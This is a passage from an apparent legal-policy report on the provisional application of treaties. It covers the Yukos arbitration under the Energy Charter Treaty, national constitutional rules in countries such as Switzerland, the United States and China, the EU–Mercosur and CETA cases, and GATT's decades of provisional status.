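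| Category | The Hague Court of Appeal, 2020; Supreme Court of the Netherlands, tentatively, 2021 | Yes | Yes, unless its law bars provisional application of such provisions |

The only issue the Supreme Court sent to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was Russia's allegation that the shareholders had committed fraud during the arbitration. The Supreme Court's notice, *Supreme Court quashes Court of Appeal's Judgement in arbitration case Yukos* (2021), confirms that its finding on jurisdiction was final. The Amsterdam court rejected the fraud allegation in February 2024.

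On 17 October 2025 the Supreme Court dismissed Russia's last appeal. De Brauw, the law firm that represented the shareholders, reports in *Dutch Supreme Court brings Yukos saga to an end* (2025) that the court did so mainly on procedural grounds. The ruling therefore did not resolve which reading of Article 45 is correct. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion, including interest, according to OSW's *Final verdict in the ‘Yukos case’* (2025).

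### What the ruling could mean for emergency duties

The Supreme Court's distinction between a conflict with national law and a gap in it also matters for treaties unrelated to investment. A government can take part in an arbitration without exercising any new power over its citizens, but many emergency measures require such powers. When New Zealand joined the IEP Agreement provisionally in 1975, for example, it had not yet passed the law that gave its government powers to carry out the agreement. If a government rations fuel without legal authority, it may well break its own law, so a gap in its powers can turn into a conflict.

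Such a government could probably decline to ration fuel until parliament acted under the article-by-article reading, but doing so would breach the treaty under the whole-treaty reading. The official history of the IEA assumed the more lenient reading of the IEP Agreement's clause, which is worded differently from Article 45, but no court has tested that assumption.

### Russia's exit and the duties that survived it

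On 20 August 2009, while the tribunal was considering its interim award, Russia notified the depositary that it did not intend to become a party. Provisional application ended sixty days later, on 18 October, after almost fifteen years.

The notice did not help Russia in the Yukos case. The tax measures dated from 2003 to 2006, when Russia was still applying the treaty provisionally, and ending provisional application does not cancel obligations that have already arisen.

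Russia's exit also started a twenty-year period, longer than its provisional application had lasted, in which the treaty still protects existing investments. Under Article 45(3)(b), the rules on both investment protection and dispute settlement continue to apply to them. Some signatories had opted out of this provision by being listed in an annex, but Russia had not. A foreign company that invested in a Russian gas field in 2008 can therefore rely on the treaty until October 2029, including against measures Russia has not yet taken.

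The limitation clause also affects these duties, because Article 45(3)(b) prolongs only the obligation a state had under Article 45(1). If the District Court had been right that Russia never had to apply Article 26, investors could not have used that article after 2009 either.

### What drafters can settle in advance

Most of the Yukos dispute over jurisdiction arose from points that the drafters could have settled in a few sentences. The most obvious is whether national law must permit each provision or only provisional application itself. A clause could adopt the article-by-article reading by letting a state leave out "any provision" that conflicts with its law, or it could require a state whose law permits provisional application to apply the whole treaty. The first option makes it easier for governments to sign, while the second gives their partners more certainty about which obligations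 will apply.

Drafters should also decide who judges whether provisional application is inconsistent with national law. The Energy Charter Treaty did not name anyone, so three arbitrators had to interpret Russian law to decide whether they could hear the case, and Dutch judges then did it again. The question took more than sixteen years to settle, from the first claims in 2005 to the judgment of 2021. A treaty could instead treat each government's certificate as conclusive. That would be quick, but a government could abuse it to escape duties it had come to dislike. Referring the question to a joint committee or a named court with a short deadline would reduce that risk, though some states would resent outsiders ruling on their constitutions.

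The dispute would matter less if states had to list, when they signed, the provisions they could not yet apply and the laws that prevented them from doing so, and could not add to the list later. The Energy Charter Treaty instead gave states a reason not to declare their limits. A state that formally opted out lost the benefits of provisional application, while a state that relied on the limitation clause without announcing it faced no such penalty.

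The main objection is lack of time. Russia told the tribunal that its legal system was changing too fast in 1994 for anyone to fairly expect a detailed check of the treaty. Governments that sign an agreement weeks after a disaster may be in a similar position. A reasonable compromise would be to let them file or extend their lists for a fixed period after signature, perhaps sixty days, and to treat anything not listed by then as accepted.

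Clauses also differ in how they treat a state's silence. In the free trade agreement between the European Free Trade Association and the Southern African Customs Union, a state "may" apply the agreement provisionally if its constitutional requirements permit, and must notify the depositary if it does. A state that sends no notice has not accepted provisional application, so its partners are not misled. The Chernobyl conventions worked in the same way, and several large nuclear states never made a declaration. If drafters treat silence as full acceptance, the agreement will cover more states from the first day, but a cautious government may refuse to sign until its lawyers have finished their review.

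## Which constitutions let a government act before parliament approves

Governments ask for limitation clauses because their constitutions differ over what they may promise before parliament votes. Some cannot bind the state without parliament's authorisation. Others can bind the state but need a statute to carry out what they promised, such as rationing fuel or overriding bank secrecy. A shortcut that avoids one of these obstacles can leave the other in place.

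Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention, a state can rarely get out of a treaty by showing that its government had no authority under domestic law to agree to it. Constitutional limits on the government therefore protect parliament only if ministers and their lawyers follow them before signing.

### Four kinds of national rule

The United Nations has collected statements from about fifty governments on how they handle provisional application, most of them made between 2012 and 2022. The rules fall into four broad types, though some countries mix them.

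| Rule | Example | What it means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| The executive decides | Croatia, Article 10 of the Law on Conclusion and Execution of Treaties (1996) | The government approves provisional application, usually when it authorises the signature |
| Allowed only where no new law is needed | Netherlands, Section 15(2) of the Kingdom Act on the Approval and Publication of Treaties (1994) | The government must leave out provisions that conflict with a statute |
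| Parliament must consent or be consulted first | Belgium, Article 167 of the Constitution; Switzerland, Article 7b of the Government and Administration Organisation Act | Belgian assemblies must assent before the treaty has effect in Belgian law; Swiss parliamentary committees can object |
| Excluded | Portugal, Article 8(2) of the Constitution | The treaty binds Portugal only after approval, publication and entry into force |

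Some governments that can decide alone often use provisional application. Croatia agreed to apply 223 bilateral treaties provisionally between 1991 and June 2022, and Belarus has used provisional application more than 200 times. In Russia, the president or the government decides, depending on the subject. Under Article 23 of Russia's treaty law, a treaty that needs ratification by statute must go to the lower house of parliament within six months, but provisional application continues if the government misses the deadline.

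Russian officials also gain the power to carry out a provisionally applied treaty, because it becomes part of the national legal system. In 2012 a citizen, I. D. Ushakov, complained to the Constitutional Court that customs officers had charged higher duties under a provisionally applied treaty that Russia had not officially published. The court upheld provisional application but ordered the legislature to provide for the publication of such treaties when they affect people's rights and obligations.

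Canada's government can accept provisional application after signature, but if Canada needs new legislation, the government waits until that legislation takes effect before applying the treaty. Canada passed an implementing act before it began provisionally applying its trade agreement with the European Union in 2017. Under Section 23 of Estonia's Foreign Relations Act, the government may apply an approved treaty early only if this does not restrict anyone's fundamental rights and freedoms.

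Austria's constitution contains no rule on provisional application, but in practice the government waits for parliament to approve the treaty. If the treaty's text doesn't allow for this, Austria declares that it will apply the treaty only after parliament approves it. Finland does the same for any provision that needs parliamentary approval. Where parliament has to approve the treaty first, provisional application only spares a state from waiting for other states. In Serbia, the government needs a parliamentary committee's agreement to apply a treaty provisionally and must start the ratification procedure within 30 days of signing. Only three of the 468 treaties that Serbia concluded over four years provided for provisional application.

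Brazil does not allow provisional application and made a reservation to Article 25 of the Vienna Convention when it ratified. It does not object if its treaty partners apply a treaty provisionally on their side. Colombia has a narrow exception in Article 224 of its constitution, under which the president may provisionally apply economic or commercial treaties agreed within an international organisation. The president must send the treaty to Congress at once, and application stops if Congress rejects it. An oil-sharing plan might qualify, but a convention on nuclear accidents almost certainly would not.

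Constitutional bans on provisional application may not be permanent. Turkey and Portugal told the United Nations that their constitutions do not allow it. Yet Turkey applied the IEP Agreement provisionally from 1974 to 1981, and Portugal joined it provisionally in 1980. Turkey adopted a new constitution in 1982, but Portugal's dates from 1976. Portugal's government attributes the ban to a "restrictive interpretation" of Article 8(2), which suggests that a later government could read the article differently.

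### When a signature alone can bind

Definitive signature binds a state without a later parliamentary vote on ratification, so national rules tend to allow it only for certain subjects or after parliament has approved the text. Article 15 of Indonesia's treaty law of 2000 lets the government conclude treaties that take effect on signature if they are technical or carry out an existing umbrella agreement. The law's official explanation mentions fields such as education, tourism and health. Turkey told the United Nations that signing is never enough to bind it.

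The Swiss government, the Federal Council, can conclude a treaty without parliament's approval if a statute or an earlier treaty approved by parliament authorises it to. It usually prefers such treaties to enter into force on signature rather than apply provisionally, since it has no parliamentary vote to wait for.

### Germany: a clause in place of a vote

Article 59(2) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, requires parliament's approval for treaties that regulate the country's political relations or relate to subjects of federal legislation. This limits provisional application. According to *Germany's position and practice on provisional application of treaties* (Talmon and Quast Mertsch, 2021), the federal government's guidelines let ministers accept provisional application without conditions only if the treaty needs neither parliamentary approval nor a change to domestic law.

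In Germany, a treaty can require parliament's approval even when the government already has the powers to carry it out. Suppose a treaty requires each state to send its neighbours the safety reports it already collects from reactor operators. The ministry may already have the power to send them, but if the treaty relates to a subject of federal legislation, the government still needs parliament's approval to promise to do so. A treaty with compulsory dispute settlement can also need approval, because it may count as regulating political relations.

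One of the government's two options in such cases is to wait for parliament, as it did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Germany could have declared provisional application of Articles 6 and 7 when it signed the treaty in June 2013, but it made the declaration only when it deposited its ratification in April 2014.

Alternatively, Germany can agree to provisional application "in accordance with domestic law", much as West Germany did with the Chernobyl conventions in 1986. This wording excludes any provision that conflicts with German law or needs parliament's approval. In its guidelines, the government concedes that the wording is vague and recommends listing the excluded provisions.

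Despite these limits, Germany has agreed to apply 51 bilateral and 19 multilateral agreements provisionally since 1949, by Talmon and Quast Mertsch's count. The government has nonetheless described provisional application as mainly relevant to multilateral treaties.

### The Netherlands: early commitment, with statutes off limits

The Dutch government can provisionally apply some treaties before parliament approves them. Article 91 of the Dutch constitution generally requires parliament to approve a treaty before it binds the Kingdom, but Section 15 of the Kingdom Act of 1994 allows provisional application if the interests of the Kingdom require it and the treaty does not conflict with the constitution. If the treaty needs parliament's approval, the government cannot provisionally apply any provision that conflicts with a statute (Section 15(2)).

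The government had taken the same approach eight years before the Act, when it excluded the Assistance Convention's liability rules from provisional application. Such rules affect rights that a legislature normally controls.

Parliament mostly exercises control afterwards. Ministers must notify it of provisional application without delay and explain why they could not wait. The Council of State, which advises on all bills to approve treaties, checks that they have done both. It has criticised a gap of almost two months between signing a treaty and telling parliament.

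If a treaty creates rights or duties for private people, the government must also publish the text and the fact that it applies provisionally. Such provisions normally take effect on the first day of the second month after publication, but the foreign minister can bring this forward to the next day. The Netherlands can therefore act very quickly in an emergency if its existing statutes do not prevent it.

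### Switzerland: the UBS agreements and the committee veto

For a long time the Swiss Federal Council applied treaties provisionally under an unwritten rule. It had to show either that essential Swiss interests were at stake or that the matter was particularly urgent. Parliament became uneasy after the government provisionally applied a 2001 agreement with Germany on flights around Zurich airport. Parliament rejected the agreement in March 2003, and the government had to stop applying it.

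A committee report published by the Swiss Parliament in 2003 explained that members may feel forced to accept a treaty already in operation, because refusing would undo law that people rely on and harm the country's credibility abroad. Since April 2005, a statute has required the government to show that essential interests and particular urgency justify applying a treaty provisionally. The government also had to consult the responsible parliamentary committees, but it could ignore their advice.

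The next dispute concerned UBS, a large Swiss bank. The US tax authority had gone to court in Miami to obtain the names of 52,000 account holders, which Swiss law barred the bank from handing over. On 19 August 2009 the two governments settled the case with an agreement that entered into force on signature. According to the Swiss government's *Agreement between the United States of America and Switzerland*, Switzerland promised to process a request concerning about 4,450 accounts within a year, and the United States agreed to withdraw its demand for the names.

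The Federal Council did not ask parliament to approve the agreement, which it treated as a way of carrying out the existing tax treaty. In a legal opinion written for the government that October, Cottier and Matteotti concluded that the Council had acted within its powers.

On 21 January 2010 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled for an account holder in a test case, as it announced in *Legal Assistance Proceedings in the Case of UBS* (2010). The tax treaty allowed Switzerland to hand over data in cases of "tax fraud or the like", and the court held that failing to declare income did not by itself qualify. The court regarded the 2009 agreement as only an understanding on how to apply the treaty, so the agreement could not widen that phrase. The Swiss Federal Council estimated in *Federal Council Aims to Execute UBS Agreement with USA* (2010) that the ruling blocked about 4,200 of the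 4,450 cases.

Signing the agreement had been the quickest way for Switzerland to commit itself, but it had given officials no new authority over the bank's clients, so the tax authority had no legal power to do what Switzerland had promised. The Federal Council accepted that the agreement was still binding under international law, and the United States was threatening countermeasures.

On 31 March 2010 the two countries signed a protocol that turned the agreement into a full treaty, gave it priority over the tax treaty and made it subject to parliament's approval. The Federal Council applied the protocol provisionally from that day, against the advice of the parliamentary committees. It argued that the tax authority could not otherwise finish its decisions by the end of August.

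According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Revised UBS Agreement Submitted to Parliament for Approval; Federal Council Passes Dispatch* (2010), the tax authority could decide cases at once but could not send client data to the United States, a step that could not be reversed, until parliament had voted. The only exceptions were clients who had consented or had already disclosed their accounts to the American authorities. If parliament had refused approval, the remaining names would have stayed in Switzerland.

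Parliament approved the revised agreement that summer, giving officials the power that the 2009 signature could not give them. In July the same court rejected a new complaint. It held that the agreement would apply even if it violated the European Convention on Human Rights or the Swiss constitution, according to Tax Notes' *Swiss Court Upholds Release of UBS Client Data to U.S. Tax Authorities*.

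Members of parliament were still unhappy that the government had overridden their committees, and they demanded a stronger say. The Federal Council offered a veto that would require a two-thirds majority in the committees of both chambers, but parliament chose a lower threshold. Since 1 May 2015, Article 7b of the Swiss Confederation's *Government and Administration Organisation Act* (1997) has required the government to give up provisional application if the responsible committees of both chambers oppose it. Provisional application also ends if the government fails to send the treaty to parliament within six months.

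The committees' veto has not stopped provisional application. Switzerland told the United Nations in July 2022 that it had provisionally applied 33 treaties since 2014 and that the committees had never objected. The government may have dropped proposals it expected them to reject, and the figures would not include those.

### The United Kingdom: ministers can sign, but only Parliament can change the law

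British ministers can commit the state without a parliamentary vote. The 21-day procedure described earlier comes from the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, which applies to ratification and similar acts. The procedure does not cover treaties that bind by signature alone, or prevent ministers from applying a treaty provisionally before the 21 days have passed. In exceptional cases, section 22 of the Act lets a minister ratify without waiting, as long as neither House has already voted against the treaty.

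The stricter limit applies to carrying out a treaty, because Parliament must pass any legislation the treaty requires. Under Foreign Office guidance, ministries must confirm in a letter that all legislative steps will be complete before the United Kingdom agrees to apply a treaty provisionally. The guidance describes provisional application as exceptional and forbids using it to bypass Parliament.

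The United Kingdom provisionally applied 29 treaties between 2017 and 2022, many of them to replace arrangements it was losing by leaving the European Union (EU). Parliament can also legislate quickly. It took one day to pass the bill implementing the Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the EU, two days before provisional application began, so members had almost no time to examine a long and complicated treaty.

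### The United States: treaties and executive agreements

The Senate's two-thirds vote applies only to what American law calls treaties. The United States can also make executive agreements with other countries, as Mulligan (2023) explains in *International Law and Agreements*, a guide for Congress. Both are binding under international law. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, cites an estimate that executive agreements make up more than 90 per cent of the international agreements the United States makes.

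Executive agreements get their authority in different ways:

- In a congressional-executive agreement, both houses of Congress authorise or approve the agreement by ordinary majorities. The United States often joins trade agreements this way.
- The president can make an agreement to carry out a treaty that the Senate has already approved.
- A sole executive agreement relies on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to conduct diplomacy.

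An executive agreement can bind the United States on signature, so the signature is often definitive. Under the State Department's internal rules for choosing between an executive agreement and a treaty, officials must consider, among other things, whether the agreement needs new legislation, what Congress prefers and how urgently the government needs to conclude it.

The US president has used sole executive agreements in emergencies. In January 1981 the United States secured the release of its diplomats held hostage in Tehran by agreeing, among other things, to move American companies' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court upheld the suspension of those claims in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* later that year, partly because Congress had long accepted such settlements. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow.

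The president has less power to carry out an agreement alone. Only Congress can appropriate money, and a sole executive agreement generally cannot override a statute. Even a treaty that the Senate has approved may need legislation before courts will enforce it. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the president could not order Texas to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice. The judgment bound the United States internationally, but neither the treaties involved nor any statute had made it enforceable in American courts.

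### What Congress learns, and when

Congress does not have to approve every executive agreement, but the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of all international agreements that had entered into force without going to the Senate as treaties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), members feared that presidents were increasingly bypassing the Senate, sometimes without Congress knowing.

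The executive often reported international agreements to Congress late or not at all. Congress responded with a series of amendments, as Bradley explains in *Amendments to the Case-Zablocki Act Concerning Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2024). A 1978 amendment required the president to explain late reports each year, and Congress sometimes cut off funds to enforce its rules.

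The latest reform passed in December 2022 and took effect on 19 September 2023. It extends reporting to some non-binding instruments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part III)* (2023). The Secretary of State must now report every month and publish most agreements within 120 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Case-Zablocki Act* (2026). The reports must identify the legal authority for each agreement.

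These duties make it harder to hide an agreement or to claim authority for it without explanation. But Congress may receive the report after the agreement has started to operate and, unlike the Swiss committees, has no automatic veto.

### Provisional application by the United States

The United States told the United Nations that it checks whether it can implement a provision under domestic law before agreeing to apply it provisionally. The president also needs legal authority to agree to provisional application. American lawyers generally treat such an agreement as an executive agreement, which must be based on a statute, an existing treaty or the president's constitutional powers, rather than on the Senate's pending vote on the new treaty.

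A government can stay within these limits by applying only part of the treaty. The United States and Russia did this with the protocol to their 2010 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons. In an aid agreement with El Salvador, the American aid agency provided only start-up funding until the agreement entered into force. Like the Swiss rule on client data, this let officials prepare while postponing the steps hardest to undo.

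The United States has also applied a treaty provisionally for years without Senate approval. In July 1994 it signed an agreement revising the seabed mining rules in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and it applied the agreement provisionally from that November. This let it take part in the new International Seabed Authority until the agreement's time limit on provisional application ran out in November 1998, by which time the Senate had still not voted.

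### Two American routes: oil in 1974 and nuclear accidents in 1986

The Ford administration avoided a Senate vote on a treaty by treating the IEP Agreement as an executive agreement. It still needed Congress to grant it powers for an oil emergency.

Congress gave the president the power to allocate oil to meet American obligations under the International Energy Programme in the Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which President Ford signed on 22 December 1975. The Act also gave oil companies a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperated in the programme, and it created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. The United States deposited its consent to the agreement 18 days later.

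Congress gave the president the power to carry out the agreement but deliberately declined to authorise the commitment itself. Section 255 bars anyone from treating the Act's energy emergency powers as congressional approval of the programme's specific terms. The commitment therefore had to rest mainly on the president's own authority, perhaps supported by the OECD's founding convention, which the Senate had approved in 1961.

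The United States therefore still had to wait for legislation, despite using an executive agreement. Like New Zealand, it might have needed the limitation clause if oil sharing had started in 1975.

President Reagan took the slower route of submitting the Chernobyl conventions to the Senate as treaties. The United States did not declare provisional application before it ratified them in September 1988.

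A lack of domestic powers does not explain that choice well for the Notification Convention, which the government could carry out through ordinary diplomatic channels. The Assistance Convention was more difficult because it included rules on immunity and liability. The government handled the two together, so it may have delayed the Notification Convention because of difficulties with the Assistance Convention.

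### China: two bodies and a list of subjects

China's constitution gives the State Council, the central government, the power to conclude treaties. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which acts for the legislature between its annual sessions, decides whether to ratify treaties and "important agreements".

China's 1990 law on treaty procedure specifies which treaties require ratification. Article 7 covers political treaties, such as those on peace or friendship, and treaties on borders, extradition and judicial assistance. It also covers any treaty that differs from Chinese law and any treaty whose parties have agreed to require ratification. Other agreements may need only the State Council's approval, or may only have to be filed with it after signature.

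Article 7 links the two powers more closely than American law does. If a treaty's rules differ from existing statutes, the State Council cannot definitively commit China to it without the Standing Committee's approval. A treaty that fits existing law and does not require ratification can take effect much sooner, sometimes on signature.

In October 2022 the State Council issued more detailed regulations on treaty-making, which took effect in January 2023. They govern how ministries prepare treaties and submit them for decision. Because they are administrative regulations, they rank below the 1990 law and cannot remove a treaty from the Article 7 list.

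China's 1990 law has no article on provisional application, but China had already applied the Chernobyl conventions provisionally in 1986, without attaching any general condition about national law. On the International Law Commission's view, the government had therefore accepted binding duties before it ratified the conventions.

China can approve a treaty quickly when its leaders want it. The Standing Committee approved the Paris Agreement on 3 September 2016, less than five months after China signed it, and China deposited its ratification the same day. The Communist Party leads both the government and the legislature, so the Standing Committee is unlikely to reject a treaty that the leadership supports. A long delay is therefore more likely to reflect the leadership's priorities than a lack of votes.

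It is harder for outsiders to predict how China will carry out a treaty, because its constitution does not state what force treaties have in domestic law. Some statutes give treaties priority over their own rules, while other treaty obligations need new laws or regulations. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires that treaties not contravene the constitution and that the state take appropriate measures to carry them out. The United Nations' collection of national statements also has no entry from China, so it would help a government negotiating with China to ask which body must approve provisional application and which Chinese laws would have to change.

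## Costs to legitimacy when provisional arrangements last

Few people object to a treaty that applies provisionally for a few weeks. When provisional application lasts for years, critics raise four main objections: parliament votes only after the treaty is operating, the temporary arrangement becomes permanent, some states carry a heavier burden than others, and partners who can leave easily are hard to rely on.

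The first two objections are mostly about democratic consent and the last two about whether the treaty works. A treaty can do badly on one count and well on the other. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), for example, set the rules for much of world trade for 47 years although hardly any government accepted it definitively.

### A vote on a treaty that already operates

Mik reports that some scholars think provisional application became necessary only when parliaments gained influence in the 19th and 20th centuries and treaty-making slowed down. If they are right, a government that applies a treaty provisionally often saves time by not waiting for parliament to decide.

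In the European Union (EU), the Council, which represents the member governments, can decide to apply an agreement provisionally under Article 218(5) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. For trade agreements, the Council needs the European Parliament's consent only later, to conclude the agreement. The European Parliament (2026) has regretted past decisions to begin provisional application without that consent.

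Julian Schramm explains in Verfassungsblog's *From Capacity to Necessity* (2026) that for years after 2009 the EU customarily waited for the European Parliament's consent before provisionally applying a trade agreement. It made an exception for its Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the United Kingdom, which negotiators finished a week before the existing arrangements expired. The two sides extended provisional application once, to 30 April 2021, as the International Law Commission notes. The European Parliament consented that week, and the treaty entered into force on 1 May.

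The EU broke the custom again in 2026, for a trade agreement with the South American bloc Mercosur. The negotiators had split the deal into a broad partnership agreement and an interim trade agreement. The partnership agreement needs ratification by all 27 member states, which can easily take more than ten years, according to Gesa Kübek in Verfassungsblog's *Has the European Parliament Shot Itself in the Foot?* (2026). The interim agreement contains only the trade rules, so the EU can conclude it without the national parliaments.

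On 9 January the Council authorised provisional application of the EU–Mercosur interim trade agreement. Five governments voted against and Belgium abstained, according to White & Case's *EU to provisionally apply EU–Mercosur Interim Trade Agreement pending CJEU opinion* (2026). On 21 January, four days after the signing, the European Parliament voted 334 to 324 to ask the EU's Court of Justice whether the deal was lawful. The Commission, the EU's executive, went ahead anyway, and the trade rules have applied since 1 May.

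The Parliament cannot vote on the deal until the Court answers, which could take until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026). The agreement may therefore operate for almost two years before the Parliament can accept or reject it. The Rio Times' *EU moves to apply Mercosur trade deal without parliament* reports that France had warned this would be a "democratic violation". According to DW, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen replied that provisional application "is by its nature provisional" and that the EU still needed the Parliament's consent to conclude the agreement.

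The European Parliament has rejected agreements that were already being applied provisionally. In February 2010 it rejected an agreement giving American investigators access to European bank-transfer data, ten days after provisional application had begun, and the agreement lapsed. In December 2011 it rejected a fisheries agreement with Morocco that had applied since February, and European boats had to leave Moroccan waters at once.

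Kübek adds that a rejection would end provisional application of the Mercosur deal too, and that splitting the deal gave the Parliament more power. If the Council had provisionally applied the whole partnership agreement instead, the Parliament would have had no formal say over how long the trade rules applied before entry into force. If the Parliament persuades the Court that such splits are unlawful, it could lose this power in future deals.

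Rejecting an agreement usually becomes harder the longer it is provisionally applied, as a Swiss parliamentary committee warned in 2003. If the vote on the Mercosur agreement comes in 2028, exporters will already have signed contracts and farmers will have changed what they grow. But some tariffs fall gradually over as long as 18 years, so the vote would still decide much of the agreement's effect.

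Provisional application can continue while a court considers whether it is lawful. Poland sued to annul the Council's decision and asked the Court to suspend it in the meantime. The Court's vice-president refused on 29 September 2026. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026), Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely, and the possible illegality of the decision was not enough by itself. The main case is still pending.

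National parliaments are voting late as well. Germany's Bundestag approved the wider EU-Mercosur partnership agreement on 13 November 2026 after half an hour of debate (Hausding, 2026, *Ja zum Partnerschaftsabkommen der EU mit den Mercosur-Staaten*). By then the trade rules had applied for six months.

### Canada: conditions set before the start

The EU's trade agreement with Canada followed the custom of waiting for the European Parliament's consent before provisional application. Parliament consented in February 2017, and provisional application began that September. But the agreement also needs ratification by every member state, and ten had not ratified it as of March 2026, according to White & Case.

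Opponents in Germany had tried to stop it before the signing. On 13 October 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court refused, partly because blocking the agreement could do lasting damage to the EU's reputation as a negotiating partner. It set three conditions for the German government's approval:

- Provisional application could cover only the parts that were clearly within the EU's own powers.
- Decisions of the joint committee that runs the agreement needed sufficient democratic backing.
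- Germany had to be able to end provisional application on its own.

Because of the first condition, the Council left out the rules on investment protection, including a controversial court in which foreign investors could sue governments, and those rules still do not apply. To meet the second, the member states agreed that all of them would have to approve the EU's position in the committee on matters within their own powers.

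The third condition is harder to judge. Germany formally declared that it could end provisional application, but it never tried to, and it is unclear whether one member state could do so for the whole EU. The Constitutional Court rejected the remaining complaints in 2022, and the Bundestag approved the agreement that December.

Cyprus came closer to testing the procedure for ending provisional application. Its parliament voted against the agreement in July 2020, but provisional application continued. Under a statement the Council had adopted in 2016, it would end only if a country's ratification failed permanently and its government formally said so, which the Cypriot government never did. A national parliament's vote against the agreement therefore has no effect unless its government passes on the result.

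The EU can reasonably argue that the parts in operation concern powers the member states have given it, and that if one national parliament could end their application, it would be deciding trade policy for the whole EU. This defence works for the Canadian agreement because the European Parliament approved it before provisional application began, but it works less well for Mercosur.

### GATT: provisional for 47 years

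GATT began as a stopgap. In October 1947, 23 governments finished negotiating tariff cuts and wanted them to start quickly. They expected that the charter of a new International Trade Organization would soon replace most of GATT's other rules. Eight of them, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France, therefore agreed to apply GATT provisionally from 1 January 1948, under a short protocol reproduced in the WTO's *Provisional Application of the General Agreement*. The others soon followed.

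The US Congress never approved the charter, and President Truman's administration gave up on it in 1950. GATT could enter into force only after governments representing 85 per cent of its members' trade had accepted it definitively, and almost none did. Members discussed moving to definitive application several times between 1955 and 1990 but kept the protocol, which ended only after the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT in 1995.

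GATT's long provisional application weakened democratic consent. The United States had joined by executive agreement, and Congress stated in several trade laws of the 1950s that it neither approved nor disapproved of GATT. Legislators thus left the central treaty of world trade in place for decades without taking responsibility for it.

Congress still had power, though. Presidents needed its permission to negotiate further tariff cuts, which it granted repeatedly, and it voted on the WTO agreements in 1994. Its refusal to approve GATT looks more like a choice than something provisional application forced on it.

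GATT's effectiveness suffered much less. It had 128 members by the end of 1994 and had organised eight rounds of trade negotiations. A permanent treaty might have done better, but governments evidently did not need one to keep lowering tariffs.

### What the clause on existing laws protected

Under the 1947 protocol, governments had to fully apply GATT's tariff cuts and its ban on discriminating between trading partners. But they had to apply Part II, which covers matters such as import quotas, internal taxes and subsidies, only "to the fullest extent not inconsistent with existing legislation". Without this clause, many governments would have had to change their laws before they could start applying the agreement.

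A Brazilian law of 1945 taxed some imported goods more heavily than local ones, which GATT prohibited. In 1949 a working party found that Brazil could keep the tax because only its congress could change the rates.

Members interpreted the clause more and more strictly. A law qualified only if it was formal legislation, was older than the protocol, and left officials no choice. Norway failed this test in 1989, when it defended seasonal limits on imported apples and pears by citing a 1934 act that allowed the king to ban imports but did not require him to.

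Members also could not go back to old practices. An American copyright law restricted imports of certain books printed abroad. Congress had set the restriction to expire in 1982 but then extended it. In 1984 a GATT panel ruled that the clause was a "one-way street", so a country that had moved towards GATT's rules could not move away again, even to where it had stood in 1947. Together with the fixed date, this rule kept governments from using new laws to reduce their obligations.

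The drafters' main mistake was not requiring each government to tell the others which laws it was keeping under the exemption. When the members asked for this information in the 1950s, only thirteen replied, and six of them named laws. Norway named none, yet it claimed the exemption three decades later. Other members often learned about an exemption only when they complained about a trade barrier. The 1994 Energy Charter Treaty also failed to require this disclosure.

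### Unequal burdens

A clause that spares existing laws favours countries whose laws conflict most with the treaty, because they have to change less. The longest quarrel under GATT was about American duties on subsidised imports. GATT allowed such duties only if the imports had harmed domestic producers or threatened to. An older American law had no such test, and GATT's clause sparing existing laws protected it. A GATT panel report records that the United States imposed a duty on Brazilian shoes under this law in 1974 without any finding of injury.

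According to SUNS (1992), a trade news service, the United States was the only member to keep this exemption for so long, which caused repeated disputes with its main partners. In the 1970s, the members negotiated a separate subsidies code, under which the United States agreed to apply the injury test to countries that joined. Its partners thus had to bargain for a protection that GATT already promised them. Countries outside the code still did not get that protection for many of their exports.

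The best defence of the exemption is that President Truman could not change American statutes on his own. If GATT had required full compliance from the start, the world's largest economy might have stayed out, and its partners would have lost far more than they lost through the exemption. Later members could also keep their old laws. The founders considered giving them the same 1947 cut-off date, but decided this would discourage countries from joining.

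That defence was strong in 1948 but much weaker by 1974, when Congress had had more than 25 years to change the law. The exemption should probably have expired after a few years, as its drafters seem to have assumed it would.

The WTO's *General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade 1994* (1994) finally dropped the general clause but kept a narrow exemption for old laws that ban foreign-built ships from domestic trade. The United States wanted this exemption for its Jones Act of 1920.

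### Whether easy exit weakens trust

Governments applying GATT provisionally could leave on 60 days' notice, instead of the six months required after definitive acceptance. Only China, Lebanon, Syria and Liberia did so, all between 1950 and 1953.

Members stayed because a country that left could lose its right to its partners' lower tariffs and could not keep the parts of the deal it liked. Returning was also much harder than leaving. The government in Taipei withdrew China in 1950. Beijing never accepted that withdrawal as valid, but after asking in 1986 to resume China's membership, it took 15 years to get into the successor organisation.

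Easy exit is more dangerous when a country can receive benefits before it has to contribute. For instance, in an oil-sharing scheme under the Vienna Convention's default exit rule, a member could accept emergency supplies one winter and leave before its turn to supply others. Drafters can reduce this risk with a notice period and duties that continue after a member leaves.

### The seabed agreement and its fixed end date

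Unlike GATT, the 1994 agreement on deep seabed mining set a final date for taking part provisionally. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had created an International Seabed Authority to control mining beyond national waters. The United States and other industrial countries rejected the convention's mining rules as too hostile to private companies. The convention was due to enter into force on 16 November 1994, so governments negotiated the agreement to rewrite those rules and adopted it that July.

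If the agreement had taken effect only after ratification, the Authority would have started under the old rules and without most of the countries able to mine. Article 7 therefore made provisional application the default for every state that had supported the agreement's adoption at the United Nations or had signed it, unless the state opted out. States had to apply the agreement only in line with their national laws and annual budgets.

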